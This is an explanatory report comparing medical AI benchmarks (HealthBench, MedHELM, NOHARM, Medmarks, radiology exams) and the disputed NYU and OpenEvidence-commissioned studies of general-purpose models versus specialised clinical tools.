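The highest possible score is 22 points, the sum of the positive criteria, because a perfect reply avoids the negative criterion. Reply A scores 6/22, or 27%, and Reply B scores 17/22, or 77%. Without the negative criterion, Reply A would have scored 64%. With a penalty of 4 points instead of 8, it would have scored 45%. The doctors' choice of points can therefore matter as much as the model's reply. A reply with a good score can also have a serious gap. If the man has been coughing up blood and didn't think to mention it, Reply B gives him no reason to worry.

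HealthBench scores replies on accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication quality and instruction following. It also breaks down results by seven conversation themes, including emergencies, global health, health data tasks and context seeking (noticing that important information is missing and asking for it).

HealthBench also has two smaller versions. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that at least two doctors validated. OpenAI published results for several of its own models on all three versions.

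| Model | Full HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 |

o3 scores 60% on the full HealthBench test, 93% on the Consensus version and 32% on the Hard version, and an advertisement could truthfully give any of these as its HealthBench score. The gaps between models also depend on the version. GPT-4o is 28 points behind o3 on the full test but only 4 behind on Consensus. GPT-4o scored 0.0 on Hard, though its replies may still have contained correct information, because penalties can cancel the points that a reply earns. More recent models do better on Hard, but even Claude Opus 5 missed more than half of the points in NAVER's runs.

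An average score is also a poor guide to the worst replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical models, reports that performance on HealthBench falls by a third in the worst case, and that models remain unreliable at handling emergencies and seeking context.

Some of HealthBench's limits come from its design. The model writes a single reply, so it cannot ask a question and then use the answer. Thorough, cautious replies score highest, which suits a chatbot that advises patients better than an assistant to a busy doctor. Critics have also objected that OpenAI wrote the test, supplied the grader and sells some of the models tested.

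### MedHELM: starting from a list of hospital jobs

HealthBench covers one kind of work, answering a message. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, began instead with a list of the jobs people do in healthcare. They drafted 98 tasks and showed them to 29 clinicians from 14 specialties, who rated the list 4.2 out of 5 for completeness and made 107 comments. The final version has 121 tasks in 22 groups, from planning treatment to scheduling staff.

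To cover every group, the team then took 19 existing benchmarks, turned five existing datasets into benchmarks, and made 13 new ones, 12 of which use electronic patient records. Such records contain abbreviations, contradictions and gaps that invented cases seldom have. Bedi and colleagues report that only 5% of healthcare evaluations use patient records. Fourteen of the 37 datasets are private, partly to protect patients and partly to keep the questions out of training data.

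Fifteen of the 22 groups have only one benchmark each. A hospital interested in one of those groups would be relying on a single test, which may not resemble how the hospital does that work.

For tasks with a fixed answer, MedHELM checks the answer directly. For free text, three language models act as a jury and rate each reply for accuracy, completeness and clarity; their ratings agreed with clinicians' about as well as clinicians agreed with one another. Bedi and colleagues tested nine models, all now old, with these results:

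| Category | Benchmarks | Typical scores (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical notes | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

The models scored lowest on administration, although it may look like the safest place to start using them. This is partly because administration includes assigning billing codes, one of several tasks involving codes or calculations that the models did poorly on. The categories use different tests, so a score of 0.6 in one is not necessarily worse than 0.7 in another.

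MedHELM ranks models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across the benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 won 66% of its comparisons and Gemini 1.5 Pro won 23%, but their average scores were much closer, at 0.75 and 0.68. A model that loses narrowly on every benchmark has a win rate of zero, so a hospital should look at the scores as well.

Bedi and colleagues also compared their ranking with general leaderboards. Gemini 2.0 Flash was in the 86th percentile there but the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th. They conclude that general benchmarks cannot reliably predict medical performance. But the 44th percentile is sixth place among MedHELM's nine models, all of them fairly strong. The 86th percentile doesn't correspond to any place among nine, so the general leaderboards probably contained more models, including weaker ones. A model's percentile can fall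 against stronger competitors even if it performs no worse.

In the latest standings recorded by the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026), from 5 February 2026, GPT-5 led the MedHELM leaderboard with a win rate of 0.703, followed by o4-mini with 0.697. Win rates depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, so comparing GPT-5's figure with DeepSeek R1's 66% does not show how much GPT-5 improved on that model.

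### NOHARM: counting what a model leaves out

A model can harm a patient by recommending the wrong thing (an error of commission) or by failing to recommend something the patient needs (an error of omission). Examination questions rarely distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues built NOHARM to measure both.

The researchers started with 4,356 written requests for advice that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. They chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, and altered details that could identify patients. Eight language models then suggested both appropriate and inappropriate actions that a doctor might take in each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case.

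Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that omitting the action could cause mild, moderate or severe harm, respectively, and ratings of 3, 2 and 1 mean the same for performing it. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean that the action's value is uncertain. The potential harm counts as severe only if all three physicians agree. To score a model's advice, another model lists the actions recommended in the advice and matches them to the rated ones.

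Moderate harm weighs 8 times as much as mild harm, and severe harm 24 times as much. Suppose a patient needs six things: one whose omission would cause severe harm, one moderate harm and four mild harm. The weights total 24 + 8 + 4 = 36. A model that recommends everything except the severe item gets 12 out of 36, or 33%, although it covered five of the six. A model that misses only one mild item gets 97%. The final score combines this measure with a similar one for how many of the recommended actions were appropriate. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they gave a stable ranking of models, not to estimate how much worse one injury is than another.

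One case involves a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction. Gemini's advice was judged weaker, although it was fluent and detailed and respected the patient's wish.

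In the July 2026 version, which covers 20 language models and four clinical tools, systems made at least one severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

In the first version, from December 2025, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors, but also 64% of those made by a program that picked actions at random. Part of the pattern therefore comes from the cases, in which a doctor has asked for help and something usually needs doing. The marking is also strict, and an action that a reply only implies often counts as missing. These rates describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice as if it were complete, which most doctors would not do.

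*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omission than from commission. It scored six models for both under a preregistered analysis plan. Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model scored above 0.61 for commission. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, but it was also the judge.

Wu and colleagues used the first version of NOHARM to ask whether existing benchmarks already predict safety. They compared three measures with five other tests, which gives fifteen pairs, and only three had a statistically significant correlation:

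- Safety, which is the avoidance of harm weighted by severity, had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA Diamond.
- Safety had a correlation of 0.64 with LMArena, a general leaderboard.
- Restraint, which is the avoidance of doubtful actions, had a correlation of 0.51 with MedQA.

None of the five tests significantly predicted completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended every important action. Two general tests predicted medical safety better than MedQA did, which fits the argument that general benchmarks suffice, but their correlations of 0.61 and 0.64 leave around 60% of the variation in safety unexplained. The models also varied widely in ability, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the correlations would probably be weaker among a shortlist of similar models.

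### Medmarks: two medical rankings that disagree

If medical benchmarks all measured one medical ability, they would rank models in much the same order. Medmarks allows a check, because Warner and colleagues divided its 30 tests into two groups. Nineteen have answers that a program can check, such as multiple-choice questions and medical calculations. The rest are open-ended, including HealthBench and tests in which the model has to question a simulated patient, and language models grade almost all of them in pairs. Warner and colleagues ran all 61 models on the checkable tests and twelve versions of them on the open-ended ones. Eight appear near the top of the checkable list and also took the open-ended tests:

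| Model | Place on checkable tests | Place on open-ended tests (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 7 | 5 |
| Baichuan M3 | 8 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 11 | 4 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranks first on the checkable tests and eighth on the open-ended ones, while Baichuan M3, a medically trained model, moves from eighth to third. With places renumbered from 1 to 8 within each column, Spearman's rank correlation between the two groups of medical tests is −0.14, so for these eight models the order on one group would not have helped predict the order on the other.

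Eight models are too few for a reliable correlation, and they are all strong, so range restriction applies here too. The three models at the bottom of the open-ended list are smaller and also did worse than these eight on the checkable tests, so the two rankings would agree better across all twelve. But a hospital would choose from the top of the list, where the rankings differ.

Warner and colleagues' results do not explain why Gemini fell. Replying to a worried patient may draw on abilities that a multiple-choice question doesn't test, such as judging how much detail to give. The graders may also have influenced the ranking, since GPT-5 mini is one of the judges on nearly every open-ended test and two GPT models came first and second. Examining Gemini's replies more closely, with doctors as graders, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

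Medmarks uses only text, has few safety tests, and relies mostly on questions that need a single reply. It found that medical tuning generally helped models on the tests with checkable answers, although differences between the models complicate the comparison.

### What a single medical score hides

Some organisations combine several tests into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* is a recent example. Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 58, followed by the same model at a lower effort setting with 56 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 54. The index is a weighted average of six parts:

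| Part | Weight |
|---|---|
| Medical and health knowledge | 25% |
| Longer pieces of office work | 25% |
| Reasoning over long documents | 15% |
| Using software tools | 15% |
| Avoiding made-up answers on health | 10% |
| Reasoning | 10% |

A two-point lead on the index could come from scoring 8 points higher on medical knowledge or 20 points higher on avoiding made-up answers. The second difference would matter much more to a hospital that wants to give doctors quick answers about drugs, but the index cannot show which one it is. A model could also lose 10 points on avoiding made-up answers, gain 4 on knowledge and end up with the same total.

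The choice of parts and weights also reflects a judgment about what medical work involves. Artificial Analysis based its weights on how often each capability comes up across healthcare jobs, so a rare but dangerous task can count for little. The part for using software tools comes from a test of support and operations tasks, which would be more relevant to a billing office than to a ward.

Clinicians' preferences can also produce a single ranking of models. On Stanford HAI's *MedArena*, doctors type in their own questions, read replies from two randomly chosen models and pick the better one. The questions are real, which is a clear advantage over an examination, but a doctor who doesn't know the answer may pick the more convincing reply over the correct one.

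A combined score also leaves out what a model costs to run. In Medmarks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 cost about ten times as much per question as the other leading commercial models. GPT-5.1, the cheapest of these models, finished second on the tests with verifiable answers.

A model's score on the test most similar to a hospital's intended use is usually a better guide than its total score. Artificial Analysis gives similar advice about its own index. A radiology department that wants help with follow-up letters could start with tests of clinical notes and patient communication, but it would need different evidence before letting the same model look at scans.

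## Comparing general-purpose models with specialised medical products

A doctor with a clinical question can ask a general-purpose model such as GPT, or use a product made for doctors. Two of the best-known are OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Both search guidelines and medical papers for relevant passages, which a language model then uses to write its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that the companies behind such tools market them as a remedy for the made-up answers of general models.

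In June 2026, a study in Nature Medicine found that three general-purpose models beat two specialised medical products. OpenEvidence, which makes one of them, demanded a retraction. Later that month, a second study found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence. Both results may be right, because the studies used different questions and marked the answers differently.

### The NYU study

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, first compared the two products with general models on MedQA and HealthBench. For the journal, the team, based at NYU Langone Health in New York, tested newer models and added a third set of questions. The final article is called *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. It uses three tests:

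- 500 examination questions from MedQA.
- 500 items from HealthBench.
- 100 real questions that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's own GPT system during their work.

Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the real questions without knowing which system had written each one. Three of them scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and flagged any harmful or made-up content. The comparison also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results.

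The HealthBench scores below come from eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The other figures come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

| System | HealthBench | Real questions (1–4) | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 | 1–3% |
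| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 | 19% |

On MedQA, Gemini got 97.4% right, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The other two general models also beat both products. The gaps are much smaller on the real questions, where Claude led OpenEvidence by 0.28 points. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four marks, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three.

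How UpToDate's answers compare with those of the general models depends on how the raters scored its refusals. If each refusal got 1 for everything, UpToDate's remaining answers would average about 3.68, which is higher than Gemini's score. If each refusal got 2, they would average about 3.44, which is lower than the scores of all three general models. Abstention, a model's choice to say it does not know or to pass the case to a person, is sometimes the best response, but a single average cannot show whether UpToDate abstained on the right questions.

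No system produced significantly more harmful content or made-up facts than the others. This is weak evidence that they are equally safe, because harmful answers are rare and the test had only 100 questions. If one system had given three harmful answers and another nine, the difference would normally not be statistically significant, but it would matter to a hospital.

The raters could also write notes on answers they had marked 1 or 2, and 101 of these notes were later sorted by type of error. OpenEvidence received 12 of the 33 complaints about omissions critical to safety, more than any other system. These counts are only a rough guide, because the notes were optional and the categories were created after the notes had been read.

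### What the reviewers objected to

One reviewer called the first version circular because OpenAI had supplied the test, the grader and one of the top systems, GPT-5. Critics had already made the same objection to HealthBench itself. The revised scores are consistent with some bias towards OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.2 led HealthBench by almost 9 points but did not lead either of the other tests. Such a bias would not explain why Gemini and Claude, which come from other companies, beat both products by more than 14 points on HealthBench. The paper now presents the clinicians' ratings as its main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

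For the revision, the authors replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three general models the study was testing, so each could vote on its own answers. The reviewer called the panel an improvement but said some circularity remained. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, similarly complained to Palmer that model graders "tend to reward family resemblance".

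The researchers sent questions to the general models through programming interfaces, but typed them by hand into the clinical tools' websites. A website can add hidden instructions or shorten answers. The researchers replied that the two companies offered no public programming interface. They also rejected the reviewer's suggestion to match the length and format of the answers, because clinicians see those differences in practice. This is a reasonable choice for comparing products, but it means the study cannot show whether a product lost because of its language model, its search or its layout.

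The systems were also not all tested at the same time. The general models answered in February 2026, while some of the clinical tools' answers to MedQA and HealthBench dated from September to November 2025. Every system answered the 100 real questions in February, so the difference in dates does not affect the clinicians' ratings.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen them during training. To address this, the researchers added 100 real questions that had never been public. The general models won on these too, so their lead can be explained without contamination, though it may have inflated their scores on the public tests. However, outsiders cannot repeat the test with private questions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that UpToDate criticised the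 sample as limited and non-reproducible, and that the researchers published their marking scheme and sample questions but not the whole set.

The clinicians often disagreed about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20. The authors point out that 89% to 95% of the marks were within one point of each other, but that is easy to achieve on a four-point scale, especially when most marks are 3 or 4. Agreement was better when the authors simplified the marks to acceptable (3 or 4) and unacceptable (1 or 2), with raters reaching the same verdict roughly 78% to 92% of the time.

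Even so, all twelve clinicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools overall. Their rankings could agree because each clinician marked about 150 answers, or about 25 per system, and random disagreements largely cancel out in the averages. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that the general models would have an advantage because they are more fluent and conversational. A shared preference does not cancel out, so if the clinicians all liked fluent answers, their rankings would agree even if fluency had nothing to do with medical quality.

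A reviewer also objected to drawing conclusions about whole categories from two clinical tools and three general models. The authors dropped their statistical comparison of the two groups, but the article's title still refers to specialised tools in general.

### The companies' complaints

OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors to call for a retraction and a public apology. In public, it focused on contamination and HealthBench's marking. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes the company's example of an answer that scored 20% worse because it lacked a specific email header. If the example is accurate, the rubric penalised an omission with little bearing on care.

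The company also alleged a conflict of interest, claiming that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product at NYU and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as its institution and the journal required. Kucharski points out that outsiders cannot check some of the company's claims because they concern events and data that are not public. A competing interest could have influenced the team's choice of questions. It is harder to see how it could have influenced clinicians who did not know which system had written each answer, unless they recognised a system's style.

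### A second study with the opposite result

Three days after the NYU article appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a new comparison, according to Palmer. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and they fixed the statistical plan before seeing the data. But the company helped design the data collection, supplied the questions, and recruited and paid the doctors.

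The doctors compared two answers to the same question without knowing which systems had written them. They chose the better answer, or called the two about equal, on accuracy, usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. Feng and colleagues report each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points for OpenEvidence. They rated the answers about equal in the remaining 40%.

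OpenEvidence had an average win difference of 24.7 points on accuracy across all its rivals. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on the other four qualities.

Several details make the size of this lead uncertain:

- OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 completed the survey. Just over half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. Its lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among these doctors and 22.6 among the rest.
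- GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference on accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and 2.1 when it was longer. OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answer was the shorter one.
- In the main analysis, doctors rated the quality of the sources without seeing the citations. They could judge only by what the text said about its sources, yet this was OpenEvidence's largest lead (38.8 points).
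- The median time for a rating was about two minutes, which is short for comparing two medical answers in five ways.

Neither study had a reference standard for the real questions, so both relied on doctors' judgements of accuracy. A convincing answer could therefore be rated above a correct one, as on MedArena.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
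|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | NYU's own GPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Raters | 12 clinicians | 149 doctors, matched to questions by specialty |
| Method | Mark each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose the better of two answers |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Rated higher | General models | OpenEvidence |

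In each study, the winner was the kind of system that doctors had originally sent the questions to. Doctors may learn which questions a tool handles well and take the others elsewhere, so questions from one tool's users could favour that tool. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical research centre and was not involved in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

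Another explanation Oermann gave Palmer was that NYU's doctors tended to type short questions, while the questions in the second study were far longer. The 20 sample questions that Feng and colleagues print don't fit this explanation well, since none is longer than a sentence and one is just "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

Both studies also used HealthBench, so the source of the questions cannot fully explain their different results. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence trailed every general model on HealthBench by at least 14 points. In the study by Feng and colleagues, doctors compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions and preferred OpenEvidence, with a win difference of 14.1 points on accuracy. The studies used different samples of HealthBench and different versions of the models, but the biggest difference was in the marking. The NYU team had language models check answers against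 HealthBench's rubrics, while Feng and colleagues let doctors decide for themselves what made an answer better. A hospital could get a different winner from similar questions by changing only the marking method.

The four clinical tools in the July 2026 version of NOHARM, the safety test, also did well. Palmer reports that they made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The four included OpenEvidence but not UpToDate. Most severe errors on this test were omissions, yet omissions were also a common complaint about OpenEvidence's answers in the NYU study, so the same product can look thorough on one set of questions and incomplete on another.

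### Models before and after medical training

OpenEvidence and GPT differ in their language model, sources, instructions and layout. Comparing a medically tuned model with the general model it came from shows much better what the medical training added. In 2024, Dorfner, Dada and colleagues reached the conclusion in the title of their paper, *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*. Later results are more favourable to tuning. Warner and colleagues compared five pairs of tuned and original models on the Medmarks tests that a program can mark, using win rates as scores.

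| Tuned model | Original model | Tuned | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.502 | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.552 | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.598 | 0.603 |

Four of the five tuned models beat their originals, but two of those results are doubtful. Another table in the same paper gives AntAngelMed 0.489 against 0.487 for its original, which is practically no gain. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model and its original is not, so its gain may come from reasoning rather than medical tuning. The two MedGemma results are the clearest.

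Baichuan-M3 scored slightly lower than the model it was adapted from on these tests, but higher on Medmarks' open-ended tasks (0.568 against 0.516). NAVER's medical model similarly improved a lot on open conversations but changed little on examination questions.

The choice of base model can matter more than the tuning, as it did in Ren and colleagues' tests of small models. Qwen3 14B Thinking, a general model about half the size of MedGemma 27B, had a win rate of 0.544, compared with 0.502 for MedGemma. Warner and colleagues expect that tuning the stronger general model would bring further gains.

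### Tasks that depend on a hospital's own records

The case for specialisation is stronger when the task is to predict what will happen to patients. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, also come from NYU Langone, and four of the six authors of the disputed study's first version are among them. They built a test from 668,331 notes in patients' records, with five tasks:

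- Will the patient return to hospital within 30 days?
- Will the patient die within 30 days?
- How long will the patient stay?
- Which other illnesses does the patient have, in the codes that hospitals use?
- Will the insurer refuse to pay?

Without extra training on the five tasks, both general and medical models did poorly on all of them except mortality. Their AUROC, for which guessing scores 50%, ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%. The team then trained a family of small models called Lang1 on a mixture of NYU's clinical notes and internet text, and tuned them on the tasks. A version with about a billion parameters scored 3.6 to 6.8 percentage points higher in AUROC than general models up to 70 times larger that had received the same tuning. It also worked on data from another health system.

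These findings do not contradict the disputed study, which cites them as the opposing view. A general model can learn from public text that lisinopril causes a cough. Public text is much less useful for predicting which insurance claims will be denied or which patients will return to a particular hospital, and the same is probably true of predicting who will miss a follow-up CT scan after a chest X-ray. The medical models that Jiang and colleagues tested without extra training also did poorly, so being a medical model was not enough. Lang1 had the advantage of training on the hospital's own records and on the tasks themselves.

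Other work supports this:

- *GLoC-EHR* (2026) found that language models without task-specific training fell far below every trained model at predicting death, long stays and readmission. Prompting them to reason step by step lowered their AUROC further.
- In *ReMedi* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash got 49.3% accuracy at predicting death, because it gave nearly every patient the same prediction. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, got 61.5%. The paper describes the results of such prompting as close to random guessing.
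- *MedJev* (2026) tested a model tuned for quick medical decisions. It beat its original at predicting death and long stays, but not consistently across tasks. For stays over seven days, a simple statistical method based on word counts beat it by 0.045 in AUROC.

A hospital that wants such predictions should therefore also test a simple statistical model, which may work better than either GPT or OpenEvidence.

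### How quickly these comparisons age

The first version of the NYU study tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team had replaced all three with newer models by February 2026, and by June the second study was using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A journal reviewer warned that benchmark studies partly measure how new a model is, which favours general models because their developers release new versions more often.

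Specialised products change too. In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced four new models, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. The company said that one of them, Darwin, answered all 660 MedQA questions in its test correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, a difference of two questions. Darwin is available only to selected partners for research. Doctors who use OpenEvidence will get another of the new models, Osler, by default, which neither of the two studies tested.

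OpenEvidence ran these tests itself, using the same benchmark it had called contaminated in June. In July its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that outside researchers would get access only if they avoided multiple-choice benchmarks. The company did note in its September results that the tests measure models working alone, which is not how doctors use them.

A hospital can avoid relying on results for old versions by repeating the NYU team's blind test on the systems it can buy now, with questions from its own doctors. With 100 questions, six systems and three raters per answer, that takes 1,800 ratings, or 150 from each of twelve clinicians.

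## Testing models on radiology images

The doctors who compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models judged answers to typed questions. In such questions, a person has already examined the patient, often read the scan, and described the findings in words. A model that reads scans has to interpret the image itself, an ability that a test without images cannot measure.

### What a written question leaves out

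*ABRA* (2026) tests models on operating the software that radiologists use to view scans. To separate finding an abnormality from the work that follows, it gave eight models the same tasks twice, once with the findings supplied and once with only the images. In one task they marked abnormalities on the image, and in another they chose a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The table shows how often four of the models reached the right outcome (1.00 is perfect).

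| Model | Marking, findings supplied | Marking, images only | BI-RADS, findings supplied | BI-RADS, images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The eight models operated the software almost perfectly when given the findings, but none scored above 0.25 at marking an abnormality they had to find themselves. A hospital that tested them only with the findings supplied would have missed this weakness and concluded that they were ready for the job.

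Three-dimensional scans are harder still. *Pillar-0* (Agrawal, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an abdominal CT scan, which often contains 512 × 512 × 768 points, over 4,000 times as many as the small square images common in image research. Each point can take up to 65,536 shades of grey, compared with 256 in an ordinary image file. Radiologists handle this by viewing a narrow range of greys at a time, with one setting for lung and another for bone, a technique called windowing. Leading medical models, including Google's MedGemma, process a CT scan as a stack of separate flat images, and some also reduce the greys to 256, which can erase faint contrasts.

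Radiologists also compare a scan with earlier ones, but most of the tests below use one examination per patient and so cannot measure this. *ABRA* does include follow-up scans of patients with several abnormalities, and in these cases the models sometimes left findings out.

A radiologist who is unsure can ask a colleague or request another scan. Most benchmarks give a model no reason to admit uncertainty, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might be right.

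### Examination questions with and without images

Radiology examinations include both text-only and image questions, so they show how much harder the images are for the same model. In *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models*, Huang, Samvelian and colleagues (2026) tested models on all 106 multiple-choice questions from the American College of Radiology's 2022 examination for doctors in training. Of these, 42 were text-only and 64 had images.

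| Model | Written questions | Image questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.2% | 64.1% | 76.4% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 60.9% | 72.6% |
| Bing Copilot GPT-5 | 88.1% | 51.6% | 66.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 90.5% | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 46.9% | 65.1% |

The models averaged 91% on the written questions and 55% on the image questions, so the overall score depends heavily on the mix of the two. If four fifths of the questions had been written ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored about 84% overall with the same abilities. A written score is also a poor substitute for an image score, since Claude came second on the written questions and last on the images. However, the differences between the models could easily be due to chance, and Huang and colleagues found none of them statistically significant.

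All five models beat the 61.9% average that doctors in their third year after medical school got on the same exam in an earlier study. The written questions may account for much of that lead, but the doctors' published averages do not separate written from image questions. Scores by subject are too noisy to guide a purchase. The models got 40% to 60% on bones and joints and 80% to 90% on ultrasound, but each of those subjects had only ten questions, so a single answer moves the score by ten points.

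OpenEvidence could take only the written part. It answered 35 of the 42 questions correctly, compared with 37 for DeepSeek V3.2 and between 37 and 40 for the five models in the table. A gap of two to five questions is weak evidence of a difference, but the specialised product showed no advantage in radiology knowledge on this test.

*Item-Level Evaluation of Multimodal Large Language Models in Neuroradiology* (2026) compared four models with neuroradiologists and residents on 106 multiple-choice questions with images of the brain and nervous system. The neuroradiologists got 91.5% right. GPT-5 scored about 24 percentage points lower and Gemini 2.5 about 22 points lower. Both did better than their previous versions, and the newer models matched or beat the residents in some comparisons.

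The neuroradiology researchers also ran the models repeatedly and found that a higher average score did not always mean more consistent answers. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right on Monday and 70 right on Tuesday, its score is stable, but as few as 40 of those questions might be right on both days. In that case, 60 patients would get a correct reading on one day and a wrong one on the other.

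Scores on such examinations have risen quickly. AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* quotes researchers who saw a "substantial leap" by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 over the models they had tested a year earlier. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* describes a comparison in which GPT-5 scored 73.8% on CT images, up from 51.5% for the older GPT-4V, but its rate of omissions across all images was also higher, at 22.2% compared with 16.2%.

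### Radiology's Last Exam, version 1

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) around cases intended to separate trainees from experts, whereas examination papers test what a trainee should know. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, from September 2025.

Radiologists and residents from several institutions sent in cases, and two experienced radiologists picked 50, looking for difficult cases with a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The set has 24 CT images, 13 MRI images and 13 X-rays. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models gave one diagnosis per case. Each model was run three times through its public website with its reasoning mode on. Experts who did not know who had given each answer scored it 1 for an exact match, 0.5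 for a partly correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

These scores come from hard cases and would be a bad estimate of performance on routine X-rays, most of which are much easier. The readers also had no patient history or earlier scans. With only 50 cases, each figure is uncertain by several points or more.

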